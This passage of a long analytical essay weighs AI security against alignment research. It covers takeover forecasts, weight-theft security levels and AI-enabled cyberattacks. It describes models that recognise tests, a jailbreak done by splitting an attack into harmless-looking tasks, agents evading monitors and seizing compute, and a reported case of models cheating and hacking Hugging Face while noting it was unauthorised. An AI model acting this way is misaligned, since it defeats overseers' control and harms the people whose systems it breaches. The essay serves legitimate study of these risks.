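However, these systems' behaviour was mostly aimed at completing a task or getting a good score, so it is poor evidence for the lasting, hidden goals that both of Christiano's mechanisms lead to. Even good evidence of a problem would not show that today's solutions will work on later models, and checking whether they will may be getting harder. Christiano warned in 2026 that models can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns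 AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

### Where Barak stands now

Barak, who now works on OpenAI's alignment team and teaches at Harvard, argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that safety would not take care of itself. The aviation industry had strong reasons to become safe, and it still took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre roughly a hundredfold. AI developers will not have that long. Barak also did not expect an automated AI researcher to solve alignment in time, because companies would be using powerful agents widely before such a researcher was good enough. He doubted that there was a single brilliant idea for it to discover.

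He has a modest idea of alignment, in which AI systems follow a detailed specification where it is clear and interpret it reasonably where it is not, even when an adversary supplies part of the input. He also considers detecting dangerous requests more important than having the model refuse them. Someone seeking dangerous advice has to get past a refusal only once, but has to escape detection every time. If a monitor had just a 2 percent chance of flagging each dangerous request, independent of the others, it would have an 87 percent chance of catching someone who made a hundred.

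The most disputed of Barak's six thoughts was that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is now poor and isolated. The damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others, so people could be safe as long as aligned AI systems had far more computing power than unaligned ones.

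One commenter replied that every dangerous new technology is a separate chance of disaster, and that defenders might have only a few years to deal with all of them. If the dangers are independent and the chance of surviving each is 90 percent, the chance of surviving five is 59 percent. Barak thought the objection assumed an infinite advantage for attackers. The commenter answered that a large finite advantage was enough. People in 1825, for example, could not have stopped an asteroid, even though stopping one is possible in principle.

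A stronger objection to the comparison with North Korea is that AI systems are much more alike than countries are, because a developer can run a vast number of copies of one model. If alignment fails for that model, it may fail for all the copies at once, including those meant to defend people. Barak's balance of power therefore requires most of the powerful systems to be aligned, which is close to what Christiano told him about defenders in 2022.

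Barak remains more optimistic than Christiano. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. He thought the worst news was that society was not preparing for AI, including its growing abilities in hacking and biology. By July 2026 he thought AI would probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. His to-do list still began with technical safety and alignment, then added stronger cybersecurity and other defences because alignment would not be enough. He did not say how to divide a budget between them.

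Much of Barak's optimism depends on what he calls bounded misalignment. Current models may cheat at a task or ignore common-sense limits to finish it, but they mostly do not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use one copy of a model to monitor another, and they regularly do. Barak compares this to asking a student to supervise a twin brother's exam, which a professor would not do, but it works with AI because each copy does the job it has been given.

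If three monitors each miss 20 percent of bad behaviour independently, together they miss only 0.8 percent. Copies of the same model will share some blind spots, so the true figure would be higher, and Barak suggests varying their instructions. But if the monitors and the model they watch all shared a hidden goal, even a hundred monitors would be useless. Barak says his view could change if models behaved in ways that only a persistent long-term goal could explain, one that stayed the same whether the model was acting or monitoring. Christiano's mechanisms would produce behaviour close to this, so further research could bring their views closer together.

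Barak also worries about AI systems that help to build their successors. He thinks misalignment will then either grow or shrink with each generation, since it is unlikely to stay exactly constant. Shrinking by a fifth each time would leave about 11 percent of it after ten generations, while growing by a fifth would multiply it by about six. He believes developers can make it shrink through investment and good execution, without new discoveries, but he is not certain.

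### Where Christiano stands now

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has become far more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the first of his three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thought the risk over those three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

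A few days later, on Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year unless developers slowed down. These figures are personal judgements and not directly comparable with his 10 to 20 percent from 2022, but 10 percent in a single year is much more alarming. His underlying argument has changed less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. His main short-term worry is that AI is automating its own development.

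He still does not think a takeover has to depend on hacking. In Toronto he described an AI that recruits human allies and sets people with conflicting goals against each other, as Gibbs reports. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Better software would do little to clear up that confusion.

His view of alignment research is not very reassuring either. According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading of models' work and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving, which is close to the plan Barak warned against relying on. People would need a way to check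 that those systems are doing the research honestly, so today's alignment work would still matter even if it did not supply the final answer.

Christiano's most urgent demand for now concerns security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. Fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view. He argues that a company might want to slow down because its models were becoming dangerous, but would gain little safety by doing so if a rival could steal the models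 or methods and carry on.

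## The case for securing AI companies so that alignment research has time

Christiano's demand reflects the view that alignment research needs security. People who share this view think the choice between the two is partly false, because a company can do careful alignment work for years and then lose its model to a thief who does none. They mean security at AI companies, not general hardening.

### How theft can cancel a pause

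Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. Its researchers discover that the newest model deceives them, so the company stops training for six months to fix the problem. If the rival keeps working at its usual pace and steals nothing, the company ends the pause with a better model and a three-month lead. But if the rival copies the weights on the first day of the pause, it catches up at once and has six months to train the model further while the company is paused. The company then resumes training six months behind, and the rival's version still has the flaw.

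Security can protect a pause without keeping the thief out for ever. The company keeps its lead as long as the pause is shorter than both its head start and the time the rival needs to steal the weights. If the head start is nine months, defences that hold for nine months protect the pause as well as perfect ones. Even if the rival steals the weights five months into a six-month pause, it ends up only one month ahead. But perfect defences would not preserve the company's lead through a six-month pause if its head start were only three months.

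Finishing the alignment work before a model is stolen would not help much either. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, said in the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that its researchers had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A thief could do the same to a stolen model. Many plans for using advanced AI safely also depend on a cautious developer. OpenAI planned at the time to have AI systems of roughly human ability do alignment research, but a thief could use those systems to build more powerful ones. Ladish did not expect people willing to steal a model to be careful with it.

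### What it would take to keep the weights

Ladish had made the general case in 2022 with Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance. Anthropic's security team then consisted of Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. Ladish and Heim expected states to attack AI companies once they saw advanced AI as strategically important. They argued that keeping attackers out would make it harder for reckless groups to obtain powerful systems, and that a company that did not fear theft would feel less pressure to rush. But the attack surface was enormous. The paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, each with a laptop, and the Linux kernel alone had over 20 million lines of code. They considered it an open question whether any company could withstand a determined state, and thought it worth answering early because many alignment strategies would fail if none could.

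RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels by the attackers that a company at each level should usually be able to stop. The study focuses on weights because they are much cheaper to use than to make. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost 78 million dollars, whereas running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

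| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who used what |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
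| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for serving customers; eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at level 4 works because weights are large. If they take up a terabyte and the machines holding them can send out only 10 kilobytes a second, a thief needs over three years to copy them through the network. But a popular chatbot also has to send answers to its users. A million simultaneous users who each receive 50 characters a second need 50 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte could be sent out in under six hours. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

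RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024 and expected that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The top levels are therefore informed guesswork, and a company that adopted every measure on the list could still have its weights stolen.

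Ladish guessed in 2024 that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3, although they needed level 5 because the most capable states would make them a priority. Ladish called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, since it required no new fundamental science. But the research might take five years, and Ladish guessed that reaching level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this would fall behind one that did not. Even a strong incentive might not be enough, since the United States badly wanted to protect its F-35 fighter and China still stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure suppliers. Ladish concluded that level 5 would require heavy government involvement.

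### Where the companies stand in 2026

Almost three years later, the two leading companies have apparently made little progress on this scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic's own risk report from August makes a much higher level hard to believe. In that report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and conceded that no leading developer had adequate security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. *Closing the AI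 Security Gap* likewise puts the leading companies at roughly level 3.

RAND defined its security levels by the attackers a company can withstand, so a company has to improve its defences to stay at the same level as attackers become more capable. Criminals with models like those that broke into AISI's simulated network would be more dangerous than the criminals RAND had in mind in 2024.

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. RAND recommends such programmes from level 2 upwards, so the incident is partly to OpenAI's credit. It does not show that Hacktron could have taken any weights,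 but a state would be a much stronger opponent than a small firm.

The Next Web reports, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic access key and used models that were not part of their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody took any model weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have taken them back.

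The companies' published commitments are not much more reassuring. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed its weight protection at non-state attackers. An earlier review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states later. The review judged that Anthropic was not on track to do so by the time it expected AI to speed up AI research dramatically. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4, and OpenAI intended to write a standard later. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names level 4. This recommendation is not binding, and level 4 would not stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

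The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises company safety frameworks more generally for having "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. There has been more progress on working out what level 5 would involve, though no AI company is known to have reached it. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and an essay published by the IFP proposes a national sprint to reach that level.

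### Ideas can leak without the weights

Critics of the buying-time argument point out that a rival doesn't need the weights if it can steal or rediscover the methods behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection considerable support, citing an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power to keep up.

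Some of the most valuable methods are the easiest to steal. Participants in a workshop of 20 experts remarked that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain such ideas, and their experts thought exploiting people was highly feasible even for weak attackers. Companies can reduce the danger by dividing knowledge among teams so that few employees know everything. At the higher levels, though, this could mean isolated offices and restrictions on whom researchers talk to and where they travel.

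But stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Protecting weights could therefore stop a criminal gang from getting a powerful model even if every idea leaked. It would do much less to hold back a state with a large AI industry, which could use stolen ideas to improve one model after another. This makes Christiano's focus on training algorithms reasonable, but these ideas, which are the most important thing to protect from a rival state, are probably also the hardest to protect.

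A rival can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the better model's answers. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, because the company sells the answers. But if a company pauses before releasing a model, outsiders don't yet have any of its answers to copy, so distillation is a weaker objection to the pause in the scenario than to weight security in general.

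### How much time a short lead can buy

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best ones trail the leading models by only months. Expensive defences may therefore only delay the day when everyone has an equally dangerous model. The case for security as a way to gain time depends only on that delay, which would be valuable if the leading company used it to develop alignment methods that others could adopt, or to help people prepare for that day.

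The objection does limit how much security is worth buying for this purpose. If open-weight developers will catch up in six months, keeping a thief out for ten years gives no more time for a pause than keeping one out for six months. The extra time also helps only if the leading company spends it on alignment research. If it instead uses its lead to build a more powerful model, preventing theft protects its profits without making anyone safer.

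Abbey Chaver, of the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in a personal capacity for more work on a short list of security problems, including the theft of weights and algorithms and unauthorised actions by AI systems themselves. Chaver thinks this work matters most if alignment is still unsolved when AI becomes dangerous, and estimates that only about 120 people have contributed significantly to it. Chaver accepts that it is reasonable to object that a true superintelligence would get past any such protection. Even then, security could help with the less capable systems that come first, which researchers would study during a pause.

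### Who controls a secret model

Chaver also lists the objection that better security may concentrate power. If no outsider can obtain the most capable model, the company or government that controls it may gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. A rival that can't steal the model might also be more tempted to attack the data centre. A reader of Ladish and Heim's argument noted that spying can even ease competitive pressure, because a company that knows its competitors are far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety.

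Ladish shared the worry about power. Government help seemed necessary, but exclusive government control over such a technology was alarming, so Ladish favoured a partnership with companies and ways of holding the government to account. Protection against insiders also partly addresses the worry, because a chief executive can't secretly retrain the model for a private purpose if several people must approve any use of the weights. This safeguard fails if the approvers are all loyal to the same leader, or if a government takes over the whole company.

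Secrecy could also damage the alignment research it is meant to protect. A company can keep its weights secret and still publish what it learns about alignment, but outside researchers often need access to a model to check those findings. Stricter restrictions on people and conversations make the public rely more on the company's own account of whether its model is safe.

### Slowing development as well

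Some people think that neither field can succeed unless AI development slows down. Christiano comes close to this view. He doubts that any current approach to alignment would control a superintelligence, and he thinks that securing the algorithms would take months. Ladish's estimate that level 5 security would take five years makes the shortage of time look even worse. In 2026 companies began to hold some models back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model outside the company. But a thief can still steal an unreleased model, and its developer can still use it to build the next one. Faisal reports that in December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned against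 letting AI systems develop and improve without adequate human supervision. Slowing down has the same incentive problem as level 5 security, because a company that does it alone may lose its lead. An analyst told Axios that if the other leading companies paced themselves and Anthropic did not commit to an internal pause, Anthropic would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Pacing therefore probably requires an agreement or law covering all the leading developers, and they would still need good security to stop outsiders from stealing their models and continuing the work.

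## How much of the risk from AI depends on insecure computers

People who rank security and alignment research differently often disagree about whether an AI, or a person using one, needs to break into computers to cause harm. One way to locate the disagreement is to ask how much of the risk from AI would remain if engineers removed nearly every flaw from the world's software, including the old programs that run hospital scanners and water pumps. People would still choose passwords, answer the telephone and decide what an AI system may do.

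Engineers may not be able to get anywhere near this, but assuming they succeed shows the most that better software could achieve. If a harm would happen even then, no amount of spending on software fixes will prevent it.

Fixing nearly all insecure systems protects against some attackers better than others. If a million systems are badly protected and engineers fix all but a thousand, a gang that picks targets more or less at random will hardly ever find one, but an AI that can scan the whole internet might find all thousand. How much it could do with them would depend on what they were, since a thousand doorbell cameras are less worrying than a thousand bank servers.

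### Crime and sabotage

Criminals and spies already use AI to attack computers. AI companies have some of the best records of these attacks because they can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

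In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had Claude attack about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as stolen secrets.

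Such campaigns have since become more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and breached at least 14 of them. Another group breached a software supplier and took data from roughly 200 of its customers.

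*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of the account holders used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. These figures cover only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, so they are weak evidence of how common AI-run attacks are overall.

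Flawless software would stop some of these attacks, but perhaps fewer than one might expect. Anthropic notes that the attackers relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. AI mainly made the work cheaper and faster. The picture is similar in a broader sample of breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent began with a software flaw. That made flaws the most common way in for the first time in 19 years, but 69 percent of breaches still began in some other way. The Center for Internet Security's summary, *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, adds that 62 percent involved a human element and 39 percent involved the abuse of login details.

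Of 100 typical breaches, 31 begin with a software flaw. If every attacker who found no flaw gave up, flawless software would prevent all 31. If they all tried a stolen password or a phone call instead, and half of them succeeded, it would prevent only 15 or 16. Flawless software could also prevent more than 31, because an attacker who gets in with a password may still need a flaw to reach the machines that matter. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the sample ends in October 2025, before AI became so good at finding flaws. Flaws may account for a larger share of breaches by now.

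Sabotage depends on insecure computers more than fraud does. Anthropic reports that intruders at one energy company claimed they could control the current in car chargers at customers' homes. Someone in another country would have to get into a computer to do that.

Alignment research helps here mainly when attackers depend on a careful developer's model. The Chinese group got past Claude's training by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a security firm. Better training might make Claude harder to fool, but criminals can switch to a less careful developer's model.

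### Seizing computing power

An AI system might be harmless on the hardware its developer gives it and dangerous with a hundred times as much. Normally the developer decides whether to give it more. A system that can break into badly protected machines can get more by itself, perhaps after the developer has seen the test results and decided against it. This route to a takeover needs no scientific breakthrough. Criminals have long hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, so an AI with roughly human abilities could presumably do something similar.

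People are already stealing AI computing power for their attacks. A company that pays for an AI model receives a key, a secret code that lets its software use the model and bills the company for it. Anthropic reports that the French-speaking activist ran attacks for a month entirely on stolen keys, and that another group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. No AI did this on its own initiative. A stolen key gives access only to a model's answers, whereas an AI that wanted to run copies of itself would need its own weights and hardware to run them on.

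That requirement makes some targets much more important than others. If the weights take up a terabyte, a thief would need more than 60 laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory each to hold one copy, and the laptops would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections for every word the model produced. Data centres would be far more useful. A funder who worried mainly about this route would protect data centres, and the computers of programmers with access to them, before protecting everybody's phones. These targets overlap, though, because a programmer's phone may hold the password to a data centre.

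Flawless software would reduce the risk from an escaped AI system more than it would reduce most other risks from AI. The system could still use stolen keys or rent computing power under a false name, but these methods are slower than exploiting software flaws and easier to cut off. Flawless software would matter most if the system were brilliant with code but clumsy at most other things. Such a system would lose its main advantage over people, and improving its other abilities might require experiments in the physical world, which take time.

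Security may affect this risk only for AI systems in a middle range of ability, since a weak AI is probably no threat to civilisation and a superintelligence might get past any protection. But AI developers have to pass through that range, and nobody knows how long that will take. If they find that a system in that range has harmful goals while it is still confined to a test, they can stop and fix the problem, but they may lose that chance if the system escapes before anyone notices.

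With flawless software, governments in this scenario would lose one way of shutting down the AI, because the secure machines it had rented would be as hard to hack as anyone else's.

Successful alignment research would remove the motive, but again only in systems whose developers apply it.

### Getting people to open the door

Fixing software does not stop people from being deceived or bribed. Anthropic found that North Korean operatives had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and then do remote jobs at large American technology companies. Some could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, because their employers gave them accounts. A hostile AI could try the same thing, or pay an existing employee for a password.

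Verizon found that deception by telephone and text message succeeded 40 percent more often than ordinary email phishing. Secure software would make it harder to impersonate someone from their own account or to steal money for bribes, but it could not stop an employee from believing a convincing caller.

There is less evidence that AI can persuade whole populations. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, one of which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Hardly anyone seems to have read them. The operations that reached the most people used state radio and television, which suggests that finding an audience is the hard part. But Anthropic stopped several operations early, and they might have done better with more time. Persuading a single guard to open a door also would not require an audience.

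Alignment research could still make models less willing to deceive people. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. Even with better alignment research, a swindler who had a compliant model could use it to defraud people.

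If people give an AI access because it is useful, it may not have to deceive anyone. According to Verizon, the share of employees using AI tools that their employer had not approved tripled to 45 percent in a year. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) warns that there is still too little evidence to tell how many decisions people hand over to AI, but it cites experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm.

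Flawless software would help somewhat even here, because it would enforce permissions exactly. An agent allowed to read a hospital's appointment list could not use a flaw to reach the drug records. But flawless software would not correct a bad decision about what to permit, such as giving an untrustworthy agent control of most of the hospital's machines.

The most serious version of this would happen inside an AI company. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that keep a hidden operation running on their developer's computers. They recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect the operation. Meanwhile the staff hand over more and more of their work, until the agents control the company and the development of its next models. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the company's models too. Cotra, who helped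 investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, thought in August 2026 that agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months, but not to complete a takeover in that time.

Good security at the company would make the early stages harder, since the agents have to get past the monitoring. It would help less as the company handed the monitoring over to the same agents. Securing everyone else's computers would hardly matter in Cotra's scenario, because people outside the company willingly give the models access. Alignment research is the main remedy for this misplaced trust.

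### Biological weapons

A biological virus infects people regardless of how secure their computers are. Flawless software could still help, for example by protecting laboratory records and the systems that DNA suppliers use to check orders, or by keeping an attacker from disabling the sensors and air filters that Buterin recommends. It would also make the weights of a model with extensive biological knowledge harder to steal. But someone who already had a dangerous model and a laboratory would not need to break into a computer to make a virus.

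Anthropic reports five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could lead to medicines but could also help someone make a weapon. It does not claim the scientists intended harm, and it does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat. In one case, virologists in a country where Anthropic offers no service reached Claude through an intermediary. The intermediary later began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

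Models do not always refuse when they should. Axios reports that in some tests Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly helped, in small ways, with efforts to develop chemical weapons. Alignment research could make models follow their developers' rules more reliably, but developers would still have to choose the rules. The same question about a virus may come from someone developing a vaccine or someone developing a weapon. Anthropic concludes that an automatic filter cannot allow all the good uses and block all the bad ones, and that only vetted users should have access to the strongest biological abilities. That policy is sensible, but every AI company needs to adopt it, because the intermediary's customers needed only one permissive model.

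### Losing influence without an intruder

The slow loss of human influence mentioned earlier does not require hacking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they could not function without them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Companies need people as workers and customers, so they have to offer tolerable jobs and products that people want.

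If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, this arrangement weakens. Companies pay less in wages, so people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxes from their work. Any company or ministry that keeps people in charge risks losing to a rival that doesn't. Companies that gain from the change can spend part of the proceeds on influencing the laws and public opinion that might have stopped it.

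Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual systems are "not sufficient" to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it. Flawless software would not prevent it either, and might bring it closer, because fear of hackers is one reason a bank or an army keeps a person in charge of important decisions. Without that fear, it might hand those decisions to AI sooner.

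The likelihood of gradual disempowerment is very uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because people who see their influence shrinking may well object while they still have some. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a strict test for this kind of disempowerment: people must lose their influence and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. Depending heavily on AI does not meet that test, nor does temporarily handing over decisions.

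But people may not notice the loss soon enough to object. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human authority in armed forces could shrink in small steps until it was gone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if developers carry on as usual and 5 percent if they take practical precautions, explaining that cheap precautions rarely address gradual disempowerment. By this one person's estimate, half the risk would remain even with the precautions.

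Researchers have only begun to look for early signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined many real conversations with AI assistants. Some users appeared to follow complete scripts that the AI had written for personal decisions involving their values, and some treated it as an authority. Conversations that could disempower users became more common over time in the feedback data, but the researchers could not establish why. These findings are only weak evidence for Kulveit's argument, because people letting an AI settle private dilemmas is still far from a government being able to ignore its citizens.

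### Adding up the routes

| Route to harm | If nearly all software flaws were gone | If careful developers' models were reliably aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and sabotage with AI | Many attacks fail, but stolen passwords and deceived employees still let attackers in | Criminals need another developer's model |
| An AI seizing outside computing power | The quickest way is closed; stolen keys and rented machines remain | Aligned systems do not try |
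| Persuasion and bribery | Little changes, apart from safer accounts and money | Models stop deceiving people on their own initiative, but swindlers can use others |
| Access that people grant willingly | Agents stay within their permissions, however unwise these are | Most of the danger goes |
| Biological weapons | Laboratories, suppliers and defences are harder to hack | Models refuse more reliably, but others may help |
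| Gradual loss of human influence | Almost nothing changes, and people may delegate sooner | Not enough, as the incentives remain |

Nobody can turn this table into a single percentage, partly because an attacker who finds one route closed may take another. For example, a hostile AI trying to get into a network might have a 50 percent chance of hacking its way in, a 30 percent chance of persuading an employee to help, and a 40 percent chance that somebody will simply give it access. If the chances are independent and any one of these is enough, the AI gets in 79 percent of the time. Flawless software would lower that to 58 percent, a reduction of only about a quarter, even though hacking was the AI's best option.

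The result is very different if the plan needs hacking at some stage. An AI that has to hack one network and also persuade an employee at another succeeds 15 percent of the time, and flawless software lowers that to zero. Zoellner's claim that stopping hacking would stop a takeover depends on hacking being a necessary step, whereas Christiano expects an AI to have alternatives. Zoellner may be right about systems not much more capable than today's, which have few alternatives that work quickly. Christiano's view becomes more convincing as systems become more persuasive and people give them more access.

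The share of risk that depends on insecure computers is therefore large for ordinary crime and the early stages of an escape, small for biological weapons, and close to zero for a gradual loss of influence. Two funders can agree on every row of the table and still disagree about the overall share if one worries mostly about criminals in the next few years and the other about a superintelligence.

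### The break-in at Hugging Face

Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's login credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

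The models cheated mostly on very hard tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. This was clearly a failure of alignment, because a well-aligned model would have reported that it was stuck. These models kept going, and some of them noted that what they were doing was probably unauthorised.

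It was also a security failure at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. On well-protected systems, models with the same harmful tendencies would have failed the test without harming anyone.

Alignment alone would have prevented the attack only if it had been extremely reliable. Some agents refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without them. Cotra counts more than 1,000 agents in the incident. If each of 1,000 agents had a 1 percent chance of starting an attack, independently of the others, at least one attack would be almost certain. OpenAI later found that running the models with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems. In this example, a hundredfold reduction would lower the chance of at least one attack to about 10 percent, but with a million agents, an attack would be almost certain even at that lower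 rate. The agents in the real incident also influenced one another, so one agent's bad decision could spread to others.

Security alone would probably have prevented this break-in, even without flawless software. OpenAI could have run the test on computers with no connection to any others, though this would have been less convenient. Monitoring might also have been enough. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This is a favourable estimate, because the company had improved the system with hindsight. But it already had similar monitors before the incident and had not switched them on for this test. One of its teams had noticed early signs of trouble in late May, but the people who handled the first security alert in July did not know what those signs meant.

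Security was therefore the easier remedy for this incident, but it would have left OpenAI with models that cheat. Cheating could also do harm where a model is authorized to use the system. For example, an accounting agent that cannot balance the books might alter the records instead. Isolation can't solve this problem, because the agent needs access to the accounts to do its job.

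## Whether defenders gain more than attackers from AI

No one can yet remove nearly all software flaws, but AI has made them much easier to find, for both attackers and defenders. Buterin expects defenders to eventually gain more than attackers. A funder considering general hardening or AI-assisted repair needs to know whether he is right, because better tools for finding flaws could make the world's computers safer or less safe.

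### When both sides find more flaws

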